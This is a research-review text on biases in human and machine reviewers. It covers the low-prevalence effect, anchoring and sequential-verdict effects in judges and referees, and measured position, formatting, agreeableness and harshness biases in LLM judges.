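Across many experiments, rarity shifts people's threshold far more reliably than their skill. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition with targets in 1% to 30% of displays to one with targets in 40% to 60%. The threshold was 1.80 standard deviations stricter when targets were rare (interval 1.46 to 2.14). The ability to tell targets from other items hardly differed, at 0.13 (−0.11 to 0.37). These standard deviations mainly describe the spread between participants, so the 1.80 is not comparable with the 2.6 for the error-minimising judge.

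The shift was larger by 0.97 (0.08 to 1.86) when volunteers were told after every display whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms a correct "no", so people learn to expect another. Without feedback, the opposite can happen. When people sort single items into categories, they tend to stretch a category as its examples become rare. For example, a moderator who has seen no threats all week may start to count rude messages as threats.

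Most reviewers at work seldom find out straight away whether they were right, so laboratory studies with constant feedback probably overstate the effect for them. The average is probably also too high because some results are missing. Small studies reported the largest shifts, as one would expect if small studies with weak results stayed unpublished, and Caruso and colleagues could obtain usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons.

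### Remedies and their cost in false alarms

Becker and colleagues list several obvious remedies that fail, including making people wait before they answer, showing the display in two halves, and using an eye tracker to point out areas the searcher has not yet looked at. Trials of a second searcher have given mixed results. Adding reviewers can even increase misses, because they share the same bias. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) re-analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, individual students missed 51% of them, and the majority vote of seven students missed more.

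Making targets temporarily common does reduce misses. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes an experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues gave volunteers 1,000 baggage images, 2% of which contained targets, and inserted ten bursts of 40 images in which half did, with feedback during the bursts. The miss rate for rare targets fell to that for frequent ones, but false alarms rose and sensitivity (d′) stayed about the same. Two later studies, with cervical-cancer screeners and airport staff, found that bursts also improved d′. The benefit fades within a few dozen cases, so the bursts have to continue.

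Probe cases apply the same idea throughout the working day. A supervisor mixes in cases with known targets and tells the reviewer afterwards whether they found them. Becker and colleagues tested this in four experiments with letter searches, adding 50 probes to 150 or 250 real displays. Detection of the real targets rose from 68.0% to 75.6% in their eye-tracking experiment and from 68.7% to 74.4% in the last experiment. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less, so the main drawback was that participants had a fifth to a third more displays to search.

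Probes helped only with targets that resembled them. When every probe contained the letter T, students became better at finding Ts but not at finding the other target, an O. The probes had drawn their eyes towards T-like shapes. Airports in many countries already add fake guns and explosives to the x-ray images of real bags, mainly to train and monitor staff. Detection reportedly rose where airports adopted the system, but the performance data are classified.

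The false alarms return when the target is hard to recognise. Chen and Howe compared double reading with a scheme in which one person read each image and used the time saved for catch trials, enough probes to raise prevalence from 4% to 44%. Volunteers found more targets this way. With faint, blurred discs made to resemble tumours, however, false alarms nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ did not improve. Chen and Howe therefore advised against a clinical trial. They tested only seven pairs of initial readers, none of them radiologists, but the contrast with Becker's letters makes sense. Probes can help people find a T by guiding their search, because a T is easy to recognise once they look at it. A blurred disc remains doubtful even after a long look, so probes mostly lower the threshold for reporting a target.

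Pressuring people to miss fewer targets can also raise false alarms. Kunar and colleagues had untrained volunteers search a set of mammograms, 4% of which showed cancer. After each block of images, the researchers falsely told some volunteers that they were missing about 40% of cancers and that most people missed 20%. These volunteers missed fewer cancers than the others but raised more false alarms, and were no better at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. When the false feedback also criticised false alarms, false alarms still rose and misses did not fall significantly. A passage explaining why the task mattered for patients worked better. It reduced misses without a detectable rise in false alarms, though each group had only 20 people.

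Money can also help. Kunar and colleagues cite an experiment in which rewarding correct answers and penalising misses reduced the effect, and *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* likewise reports that reward reduces it. Penalising misses should also increase false alarms, because it gives people a reason to lower their threshold.

Teams can also correct reviewers' answers afterwards instead of trying to change how they judge. Epping and colleagues tried this with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where 20% of the cells to be labelled were cancerous. When people gave yes-or-no answers and the test images that came with feedback had the same 20% prevalence, the majority vote of nine labels missed 28% of the cancerous cells. Making half of the test images cancerous reduced misses and increased false alarms, as the bursts had. In another version, people gave probabilities, and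 the researchers used the test images to correct each person's probabilities for their usual bias. They then averaged nine corrected probabilities and corrected the average again. Misses fell to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. The averaged answers had ranked the cells well even before correction, and only the cut-off for calling a cell cancerous was in the wrong place.

Employers could also choose reviewers who are good at finding rare things. In Peltier and Becker's study, a short set of tests explained more than half of the differences between people in rare-target accuracy, and did not select people who merely said "yes" more often. Much of the predictive power came from how well someone searched when targets were common, which takes far less time to measure than how well they find rare ones.

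### A machine with a fixed cut-off

If a program scores each case separately and flags every score above a fixed threshold, a run of a thousand harmless cases does not change what it flags. As long as the targets stay the same, it misses the same share of them at 1% prevalence as at 50%.

If a program keeps the same threshold when targets become rare, most of its alarms can be false. With a d′ of 2 and a threshold set for 50% prevalence, only about one alarm in 20 is genuine at 1% prevalence. Somebody still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each target detected, but they can do so once and openly. A program can also learn people's tendency to miss rare targets. When Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on the yes-or-no labels from people who had missed 28% of the cancerous cells, the networks missed 24%.

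### Checking a machine that is nearly always right

A person checking a machine's output is searching for its mistakes, and if the machine is right 99 times in 100, those mistakes have a prevalence of 1%. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that verifying highly accurate output can therefore become more expensive as accuracy improves. It cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant also rises with accuracy.

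Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested the idea directly. People searched 120 images for a perfect T, helped by a simulated machine that drew a box around any T it had supposedly found. The machine's accuracy varied by group, from 50% to 95% of images. When it boxed the wrong shape in an image without a T, people only had to look inside the box to catch the error. Nearly everyone caught it when the machine was often wrong, but people caught it significantly less often at 95% accuracy than at 50%.

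This evidence is modest. At 95% accuracy, each of the roughly 35 people saw only two errors of that kind. In a larger follow-up with machines that were 70%, 80% or 90% accurate, detection again tended to fall as accuracy rose, but the trend was not statistically significant. Errors in the experiments were never as rare as 1%, where the prevalence effect should be much stronger, and people got no feedback, which should have weakened the effect. The experiments also cannot separate the effect of rare errors from the effect of trust in the machine, since people who see few errors have good reason to trust it.

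Even if checkers catch a smaller share of a machine's errors, fewer may remain if the machine makes fewer to begin with. If a machine errs on 1,000 of 10,000 items and its checker misses 30% of the errors, 300 remain. If a better machine errs on 100 and the checker misses 60%, only 60 remain. But the checker now reads 250 items for every error caught, up from about 14. Planting known machine errors in the real output might keep checkers alert, as fictitious guns do at airports. If Becker's results carry over, the planted errors would have to resemble the real ones, which is difficult when the machine's remaining errors are of kinds nobody has seen yet.

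## How far do irrelevant numbers and earlier cases pull human judgement?

Seeing a number or an earlier verdict can also pull a reviewer's judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. A buyer who hears that a used car costs €9,000 will usually offer more than one who hears €6,000, even if both inspect the same car. The pull may be sensible here, since sellers know something about what they sell, but the best-known experiments use numbers that carry no information.

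In 1974 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of volunteers. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that got a 10 and 45 in the group that got a 65, as Bornmann and Ganser (2025) recount in *Are quality assessments in science affected by anchoring effects?* The anchoring index expresses the pull as a single number:

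anchoring index = difference between the groups' mean estimates / difference between their anchors

If we use medians instead of means, the index for the wheel experiment is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 would mean that people ignored the anchors, and an index of 1 would mean that their estimates moved as far as the anchors did.

Reviews of many experiments usually report a different measure, d or g, which divides the difference between the groups by the spread of answers within them. If the answers in each wheel group had a standard deviation of 20 points, d would be 1. If the standard deviation were 40, d would be 0.5. The index would be 0.36 in both cases. A large d means that the anchor's effect is large compared with ordinary disagreement between people, which may itself be small.

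### Half a century of experiments

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 effect sizes and finds an average g of 0.825 (interval 0.765 to 0.884). With an effect of that size, a random person shown a high anchor gives a larger answer than a random person shown a low anchor about 72% of the time, compared with 50% if anchors had no effect. The effect remains large after adjusting for extensive publication bias, and an earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, describes the reduction as small. Anchoring is therefore much better established than decision fatigue.

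However, the average is a poor guide to the effect in any particular task, because the results vary far more than chance would explain. For example, in *Anchoring in economics*, Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2021) combined 53 studies of how much people would pay for something or accept in exchange for it, and found a moderate effect, smaller than the early studies had reported.

In the fifty-year analysis, anchoring was weaker or absent when the number was random, when it measured something other than what people had to estimate, and when people came across it without comparing it with their answer. It was also weaker when people were rewarded for accuracy or helped to resist the anchor. But experiments that pay for accuracy may differ from the rest in other ways, and comparing studies cannot separate the effect of the money from these differences.

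*A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators* gets around this by varying the conditions within a single preregistered study of 1,968 people. Anchors had a stronger pull when they were more extreme or when people's minds were busy with something else. They had a weaker pull when they gave less information about the answer or came with help in resisting them. Rewards and a page break between the anchor and the question made little or no difference. The comparison between studies suggested otherwise for rewards, but the metastudy is better evidence on that point because it was designed to test cause and effect. People who felt they knew more about the subject were less anchored.

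The finding about mental load is less certain than the rest. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024), in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects*, repeated earlier experiments and found that neither mental load nor a warning changed the effect. The two results may be compatible, because the earlier experiments came from a line of research on anchors that people produce themselves, as when someone estimates the freezing point of vodka by starting from that of water. In the metastudy, the researchers supplied the anchors.

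### Random numbers and passing glances

Random anchors such as the wheel of fortune tend to have weaker effects, so an index of 0.36 is probably a poor guide to how much irrelevant numbers affect judgement in general. The effect is unlikely to be zero, though. According to a comment on *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, the statistician Andrew Gelman has often used the same question as a classroom demonstration, with the number on a slip of paper, and estimates have generally moved in the predicted direction.

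Bornmann and Ganser ran a much larger test on a task closer to refereeing. In it, 12,041 researchers rated the quality of a paper they had cited some years earlier, on a scale from 1 to 100. Some first saw a random "access code" between 1 and 99 and had to say whether their rating would be higher or lower than the code. Each extra point on the code raised the rating by 0.0975 points, giving an anchoring index of about 0.10. Replacing a code of 10 with a code of 65, the same change as on the wheel, would raise the rating by about 5 points, or a third of the standard deviation of all the ratings.

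Telling researchers that the code served as an anchor reduced the index only to 0.07. Knowing the paper well did not protect them from anchoring, although in the metastudy better-informed people were less anchored. Fewer than 3% of the researchers invited took part, so the exact figure may not hold for referees in general. But the code was random, so the quality of the papers cannot explain the difference.

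Other groups saw how many times the paper they were rating had been cited. These counts had no significant effect once the analysis compared ratings of the same paper. Bornmann and Ganser take this as a sign that citations reflect quality, so the counts added nothing to what the raters already knew. However, the counts shown for a given paper differed only by whether they covered three years or five, and such small variation makes an effect hard to detect. The estimates are compatible with an effect nearly as strong as that of the random code.

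In an earlier survey, the same team had asked researchers only to type in the code, which had no effect on their ratings. The different result fits the fifty-year analysis, in which a number has more influence when people have to compare it with their answer. The evidence that people are influenced by numbers they notice only in passing is poor. According to Replication Index, a website that checks the reliability of psychological research, studies of such anchors suffer from publication bias. One of the better studies, based on the sales of 1,477 cars, found an effect of about 0.2 standard deviations. For numbers shown too briefly to notice, FORRT's *Subliminal anchoring* records a failed replication with two large, preregistered attempts.

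### Prosecutors, hecklers and dice

Errors by professionals are harder to excuse than errors by volunteers guessing about the United Nations, because professionals have training and their decisions matter. The psychologist Birte Englich and colleagues gave German lawyers realistic case files, with witness and expert statements and the relevant passages of the penal code. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) reports that even without an experimental anchor, experienced judges' decisions in the same shoplifting case ranged from acquittal to 15 months in prison.

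The experiments varied a number that the lawyers saw before choosing a sentence. In the first, 19 young trial judges read a rape case in which the prosecutor demanded either 2 or 34 months, according to the teaching site InThinking. A prosecutor's demand may be informative, so later versions took the number from someone without legal expertise or from chance. In one, a spectator shouted either "Set him free!" or a demand for five years.

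In the dice experiment, from *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), participants sentenced a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They rolled dice to determine the prosecutor's demand, and the dice were loaded to give either 3 or 9 months. They wrote the number down, said whether it was too low, too high or about right, and then chose a sentence. Those who had rolled the higher number gave longer sentences, although 79% described the number as irrelevant to their decision. These participants were junior lawyers with some first experience of criminal courts, not experienced judges as the experiment's reputation suggests. Practising judges and prosecutors, with 13 years' experience on average, took part in a companion experiment where, instead of rolling dice, they read in the instructions that the demand was random.

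The effect sizes come from Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*.

| Participants | Source of the number | Low and high anchor | People | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young trial judges | Prosecutor | 2 or 34 months | 19 | 1.58 |
| Legal professionals | Journalist's question | 1 or 3 years | 42 | 0.83 |
| Judges and prosecutors | Random, as they were told | 3 or 9 months | 39 | 0.71 |
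| Junior lawyers | Dice | 3 or 9 months | 52 | 0.80 |

These experiments are small. With 52 people, a measured d of 0.80 is compatible with a true effect anywhere from about 0.2 to 1.4. The heckler experiment was larger and gave mixed results, with a d of 0.92 in one comparison of 90 people and 0.16 in another of 84. There seems to be no direct replication of the dice experiment. The closest is a 2015 study by Englich and Andreas Glöckner. In groups of 44 people, an irrelevant anchor had an effect of 0.74 and a relevant one an effect of 1.49. That supports the general idea, but Englich had also run the dice experiment.

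Bystranowski and colleagues combined 29 legal studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them lawyers or law students. Seeing an anchor shifted people's judgements by an average of 0.58 standard deviations compared with seeing none, or 0.40 after correcting for missing studies. The average difference between people who saw a high anchor and people who saw a low one was 0.91 standard deviations, or 0.62 after correction. The corrected figures are probably nearer the truth, although such corrections are unreliable when studies differ as much as these do.

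Legal training offered little protection against anchoring. The shift was 0.49 among professionals and 0.64 among laypeople, a difference too small to rule out chance. Irrelevant anchors did not have a clearly smaller effect than relevant ones (0.52 against 0.59). In Englich's experiments, experienced judges gave sentences as biased as those of junior lawyers, and the main difference was that the judges felt surer of theirs.

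Legal caps on damages are meant to keep awards down, but they can raise them because jurors treat the cap as a starting point. A defendant's lower counteroffer has only a modest effect, about 0.24 standard deviations. Even defence lawyers move their own recommendations towards the prosecutor's demand, so Englich suggests letting the defence speak first.

Nearly all of this evidence comes from invented cases on paper. Berthet (2022), in *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals' Decision-Making*, reviewed research on biases in four professions and found that the work in law and medicine relies mainly on such cases, which may not resemble real decisions closely enough. A trial lasts longer than a questionnaire, and judges hear many numbers besides the sentence the prosecutor demands. Court files do show that sentences follow prosecutors' demands, but prosecutors demand more in worse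 cases, so the two would rise together even if the demands had no effect on judges.

### Three explanations and a test

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too early. Someone who starts from 65% and thinks it too high might go down and stop at 45%, the first figure that seems plausible. Someone who starts from 10% would go up and stop near the low end of the plausible range.

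A second explanation is selective recall. To decide whether nine months is too much for a shoplifter, a judge considers whether nine months could be right and remembers facts that fit, such as the eleven earlier thefts. These facts are still fresh when the judge chooses the sentence. A third explanation, scale distortion, is that the number changes how the judge uses the answer scale. The judge's opinion of the crime stays the same, but five months sounds lenient once the judge has heard "nine months", so the judge picks a higher number to express it.

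Asking reviewers to compare essays instead of marking them may help if scale distortion is right, because an anchored grader still knows which of two essays is better and has only put the wrong number on each. It may not help if selective recall is right, because the anchor has changed which strengths and weaknesses the grader notices.

Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, tested the first explanation by turning it into a formula. People move away from the anchor in steps, with a pause between them, until they reach their last step:

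distance from the anchor = length of a step × number of steps completed

Suppose someone estimating the length of a river starts from 4,000 km and adjusts by 100 km every two seconds, up to ten times. The estimate has moved by 300 km after six seconds and by 1,000 km after 20 seconds. People in a hurry should therefore end up closer to the anchor.

Time pressure did not make people rely more on anchors, the numbers they see before making an estimate, in any of four preregistered studies with 898 people in all. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after seeing an anchor that was either half or twice the true length. A time limit cut the median time for the task from 266 to 124 seconds. The gap between estimates after high and low anchors was 1,629 km with the limit and 1,507 km without it, a difference that chance could easily produce.

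The four failed tests are weaker evidence against the model than they seem, because two of them produced no normal anchoring effect that time could have changed. In one, people marked distances between cities on a line instead of typing a number, and their estimates moved away from the anchor. In the other, people chose between two answers, and the anchor had no effect. In the river study, people under time pressure may have taken their adjustment steps faster, and the interval still includes a moderate effect of time (up to 0.38 standard deviations). Röseler and colleagues want to discard the present version of the model, but they consider some other form of adjustment the most promising explanation. The metastudy's results also support adjustment, partly because mental load strengthened anchoring.

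Selective recall has less support. Röseler and colleagues regard it as already falsified, citing failed replications of a key result. It also implies that the effect should be stronger when people are explicitly asked to make a comparison with the anchor, but Bystranowski and colleagues found no significant difference between legal studies that asked for this comparison and those that only showed the number.

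Scale distortion has mixed support. *Anchoring without scale distortion* describes a test in which people made several other comparisons on the same scale between seeing the anchor and giving their estimate. These comparisons should have diluted any distortion, but the anchor still affected the estimates. The scale does affect judges, though. In *Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* by Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie (2015), which covers more than 600 trial judges in three countries, judges gave shorter sentences when they had to state them in months rather than years. Several mechanisms may be at work, and which one dominates may depend on how people have to answer.

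### The previous case

Many reviewers decide one case after another, so the last verdict might influence the next. Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue studied this in *Decision Making Under the Gambler's Fallacy* (2016) among asylum judges in the United States, loan officers in India and Major League Baseball umpires. If the order of cases is unrelated to their merits, a "yes" should be as likely after a "yes" as after a "no". In all three groups, a "yes" made another "yes" less likely, the opposite of what we would expect if people anchored on the last verdict.

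| Decision-makers | What made the comparison fair | Fall in the chance of "yes" after a "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Asylum judges | Random assignment of cases within a court, heard roughly in order of arrival | Up to 3.3 percentage points |
| Loan officers | Real past applications, in random order | 8 points when pay did not depend on accuracy |
| Umpires | Camera records of where each pitch went | 1.5 points, and more for borderline pitches |

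The figure for asylum judges comes from the kinds of cases where the effect was strongest, and the effect across all cases was smaller. Still, a few percentage points matter when a judge is deciding whether to send someone back to a country they fled.

Chen and colleagues attribute the pattern to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance evens out quickly, so that tails is "due" after three heads. A loan officer who has just approved two applications may expect the third to be bad before opening the file. Consistent with this, the effect was stronger after two similar decisions in a row. It was weaker among experienced decision-makers and faded when loan officers had a stronger financial incentive to be right. Learning cannot easily explain the effect, because an officer who infers from a run of good applications that the pool is better than expected should approve more applications.

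Chen and colleagues acknowledge that contrast is harder to exclude. An ordinary asylum claim may look weak after a harrowing one. Contrast is a reaction to the quality of the previous case, whereas the gambler's fallacy is a reaction to the previous verdict. Either way, two reviewers who read the cases in the same order can make the same mistake on the same case. Giving each reviewer a different random order would help to prevent this, although reversing the order did not help against fatigue in breast screening.

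Similar verdicts can also cluster. In the Israeli parole hearings, favourable rulings were slightly more likely to follow favourable ones, but the order of cases was in dispute. Similar cases may have been heard together, which would produce similar rulings even if no ruling influenced the next. Unless cases come in random order or there is an independent record of their merits, a sequence of verdicts is weak evidence that one verdict biased the next in either direction.

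### When following an anchor is no error

Somebody who knows little should move towards the estimate of somebody who knows more. The question is how far. If the judge's own estimate and the anchor are both right on average, and their errors are independent, the most accurate combination gives the anchor a weight of

(own error)² / [(own error)² + (anchor's error)²]

where each error is the typical size of the miss, measured as a standard deviation. Suppose a dealer's valuation of a used car is typically off by €300 and a colleague's by €400. The colleague's figure then deserves a weight of 90,000 / 250,000, or 0.36. Using it reduces the typical error from €300 to €240.

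The weight is also the anchoring index the dealer should show, since each extra €100 in the colleague's figure should raise the dealer's by €36. An index of 0.36, as on the wheel of fortune, would be right if the number came from a slightly less accurate colleague. The index of 0.10 in the survey of researchers would be right for a source whose errors were three times as large as one's own, whereas the correct index for a random access code is zero.

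Real anchors often don't meet the formula's conditions. A prosecutor or plaintiff has an interest in asking for too much, so a judge should correct for that before giving the demand any weight. The demand may also rest on the same file the judge has read, in which case following it counts the same evidence twice. Past awards in similar cases are a better guide, and courts also owe the parties consistency with them.

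Bystranowski and colleagues describe a test of whether people use a demand for damages as information. If they do, a higher demand should make them think the victim suffered more. In an experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Brian Bornstein, higher demands raised the damages that people awarded but didn't change their view of the harm. However, Englich reports that the size of the demand affected how likely people thought it was that the defendant had caused the injuries. They may therefore have treated the demand as evidence about who was to blame, though not about how badly the victim was hurt.

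A shared anchor also makes reviewers look more reliable than they are. Suppose two editors would independently score a paper 60 and 70, but both first see a score of 90 from an earlier referee or a machine. With an anchoring index of 0.36, their scores become 70.8 and 77.2. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 6.4, even if the 90 was a mistake and neither editor learned anything from it.

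## What systematic errors do machine judges make?

A bias in a machine judge can affect every case the program handles, whereas an anchor misleads only the people who see it. In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues described how LLMs comparing chatbot answers favoured answers in a particular position, longer answers and answers they had written themselves. A later set of tests, called CALM, covers twelve biases. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested newer judges for nine of these and found that position bias had almost gone and the preference for longer answers had reversed. Differences in how harshly judges mark have had less publicity and remain large.

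### Swapping two answers

Position bias is a tendency to prefer an answer because of where it appears. To detect it, researchers show the judge two answers, then show the same answers in the opposite order. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) calls a change in the preferred answer a position flip.

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders, which gives 200 verdicts. In 80 pairs it prefers the same answer both times. In 16 it picks whichever answer comes first, and in 4 whichever comes second, so the flip rate is 20%. The answer shown first wins 80 + 32 = 112 verdicts, or 56%, so the position bias, measured as the distance from 50%, is 0.06. If the 20 flips had split evenly, the flip rate would still be 20% but the bias would be zero.

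Some flips are noise, because a judge may change its verdict even when it sees the same order twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract the share of verdicts that change when the same order is repeated. If that share were 5% in the example, the swap would account for 15 points. On their 439 pairs, the swap accounted for 37 and 21 points for two judges from 2024, and at most 6 for five judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5.

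Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a wider range of position bias among 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026, from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model that favoured one position 69% of the time. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026), which used multiple-choice questions and questions about several documents, also found the most bias in small models. It found stronger bias in languages other than English and almost none in models that reason at length before answering. However, of the three reasoning models for which Norman and colleagues had predicted a bias below 0.05, GPT-5.4 reached 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 reached 0.094.

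Position bias also depends on the task. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) had four judges choose the better of two summaries, with no ties allowed, and between 24% and 53% of their verdicts flipped when the order was swapped. Those rates include noise, but noise can't explain the results for Claude Haiku 4.5 in *BayesJudge* (2026). In the 908 comparisons of summaries where order affected its verdict, it picked whichever summary came second in 794 and whichever came first in one. On the chatbot answers that Norman and colleagues used, the same model had a bias of only 0.041. A judge that passes the swap test on one task may therefore fail it on another.

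The usual remedy for order bias is to show the judge the two answers in both orders and declare a tie if its verdicts conflict. This requires twice as many verdicts and can discard correct ones. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that it lowered accuracy by 4 to 13 percentage points on a test where one answer was clearly better.

### Length and formatting

Early machine judges favoured long answers more than people did. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges (below 0.011). Length could still affect verdicts, because long and short answers also differ in quality, and a length bias could cancel out that difference.

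Lukassen and colleagues isolated the effect of length by padding one answer in each pair. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured the padded answers, but all five judges from 2026 penalised them, so often that they favoured the worse answer when the better one was padded. Whether penalising padding is an error is debatable. The prompt included an instruction to ignore length, but the two answers were equally correct and differed mainly in clarity, which padding tends to reduce.

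LLM judges' preference for formatting is easier to call a bias, because *Judging the Judges* also measured people's preferences on the same pairs. Human annotators chose the version with markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) 57% of the time, while four of the five LLM judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict reduced the preference, but most of it remained.

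Maia Polo and colleagues argue that corrections should aim to match human preferences, since removing a preference that people share can make a machine judge less like them. Here the target would be 57%, not 50%. People can also write text specifically to sway a machine judge.

### Consistent but wrong

Repeating a judgement many times averages out most of the noise, so the remaining disagreement between two judges is mostly systematic. In Yagubyan's experiment, two judges each compared 29 pairs of answers 50 times. A single verdict matched the same judge's majority verdict 86% of the time, but the two judges' majority verdicts agreed on only 22 pairs (76%).

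The 76% is based on so few pairs that the true rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 88%, and in three of the seven disagreements one judge had called a tie. When a judge's verdicts on a pair split nearly evenly, even the majority of 50 verdicts is partly luck. Still, the result shows why asking the same judge again is a poor substitute for asking a different one.

The noise was concentrated in 15 of the 29 pairs, where 23.6% of verdicts went against the majority, compared with 2.9% on the other 14. On average, 11 trials were enough to give their majority verdict a 95% chance of matching the 50-trial verdict. Turning off the random element in word choice cut the share of verdicts against the majority from 13.3% to 2.8% for one judge and from 13.9% to 7.9% for the other. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning altered the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases.

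Yagubyan's finding that one model favoured the first answer is less certain, because that model wrote all the answers labelled "first" and may have been favouring its own writing. *BayesJudge* found that the model leaned towards the second position when comparing summaries.

High consistency can also hide a bias, since a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B had reliability above 0.95 when Norman and colleagues repeated the same comparisons, yet they had the two strongest position biases in the study.

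### Reluctance to reject wrong answers

Machine judges are often used to accept or reject a single piece of work. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of judgement using 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students. Fourteen LLMs wrote feedback on the programs, and the same 14 then checked all the feedback. Human experts had labelled each comment from six of the models as valid or invalid. The labelling took about 200 hours for five of those models.

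The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback, a pattern Jain and colleagues call agreeableness. This is hard to see in overall accuracy because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. Out of 1,000 comments, a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would accept 888 of the 925 valid ones and reject 19 of the 75 invalid ones. Its accuracy would be about 91%, compared with 92.5% for a program that accepted every comment.

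Agreeableness depends partly on a judge's threshold for accepting feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected 53.5% of the invalid feedback, more than any other judge, but it also accepted the smallest share of the valid feedback, 83.8%. Those rates imply a d′ of about 1.1, the same as for a judge that rejects 25% of invalid feedback and accepts 96% of valid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro was therefore stricter than a typical judge but hardly better at telling good feedback from bad. A majority vote of the 14 judges did not help, since it rejected only 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four judges objected worked better. This rule rejected 30.9% of the invalid feedback and still accepted 95.5% of the valid feedback, although Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose the number four.

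If someone has measured a judge's two rates on labelled examples, they can correct its totals. With p as the true share of valid comments, the judge in the example accepts

0.96p + 0.75(1 − p)

of all comments. If it accepts 94.4%, p is (0.944 − 0.75) / 0.21, or about 92%. Dividing by 0.21 also magnifies any mistake in the accepted share almost fivefold, so the rates have to be accurate. Jain and colleagues estimated the rates of all 14 judges together, using human labels for five of the feedback writers, and brought the largest error in the estimated shares down to 1.2 percentage points. The correction improves the estimate of how much feedback is valid but doesn't identify which comments are wrong.

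These figures describe one task and models released up to mid-2025. The human experts supplied the right answers, so the study can't show how agreeable an ordinary human checker would have been.

### Harsh and lenient markers

LLMs are often harsher than people when they mark on a scale. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) examined this in an audit whose hypotheses and methods were fixed before the data came in. Twelve LLMs from four companies each marked 977 Brazilian practice essays three times, scoring five skills out of 200 points each. Eleven of them also marked 1,400 essays in English.

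On the Brazilian essays, which were marked on a scale of 1,000, the judges' average marks ranged from 189 points below the human average (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above it (Llama 3.3 70B). Yet every judge's correlation with the human marks was between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation measures how closely two sets of marks rise and fall together, so taking 189 points off every essay would not change it. A team that picks its judge by correlation alone won't notice how harsh it is.

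The human marks for the Brazilian essays came from online correction services, and the markers aren't identified in the data. The English essays allow a firmer comparison because two trained raters had marked each one. The two raters' averages differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the averages of the 11 LLMs were spread over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven averages tend to cover a wider range than two, so Sunkavalli also compared standard deviations, which were 8 to 15 times as large among the LLMs. All 11 LLMs marked lower than the human raters on all four sets of essays.

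The comparison is somewhat unfair to the machines, because the human raters had trained for the task, whereas the LLMs received a written rubric and had no room to reason before giving a mark. The rubric's wording also matters, since paraphrasing it considerably changed the ranking of judges by harshness in English, though it hardly changed the ranking in Portuguese.

Harshness matters most when there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite would have failed 56% of all the Brazilian essays despite their passing human marks. Raising its marks by its average gap from the human marks on 100 essays reduced these false fails to 10%, but another 16% of essays then passed despite failing human marks. Across all the judges, this adjustment cut the typical error from 191 points to 160. The remaining error came from the judges' disagreements with the human marks on individual essays.

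Averaging repeated marks does not solve the problem either. Every judge needed only one or two markings to give a stable score, but on three of the four English sets even the best LLM differed more from the human marks than the two human raters differed from each other.

A single adjustment may also treat good and bad writers differently. The LLMs marked the weakest fifth of the Brazilian essays 62 points above the human marks and the strongest fifth 216 points below. Part of this pattern is a statistical artefact, because essays with very high human marks are often ones the human overrated. Sunkavalli checked for this by sorting the English essays by one rater's marks and comparing the LLMs' marks with the other rater's. The pattern held in two of the four essay sets, disappeared in the third and reversed in the fourth.

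*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found a similar difference in rubric-based marking of essays by learners of English. Human raters gave one of the top two levels in 36.3% of their judgements, but none of the three main LLM judges did so in more than 4.2%. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the written rubric. One specialised judge, the Decider, matched the raters about as well as they matched one another, so machine judges do not inevitably mark these essays harshly.

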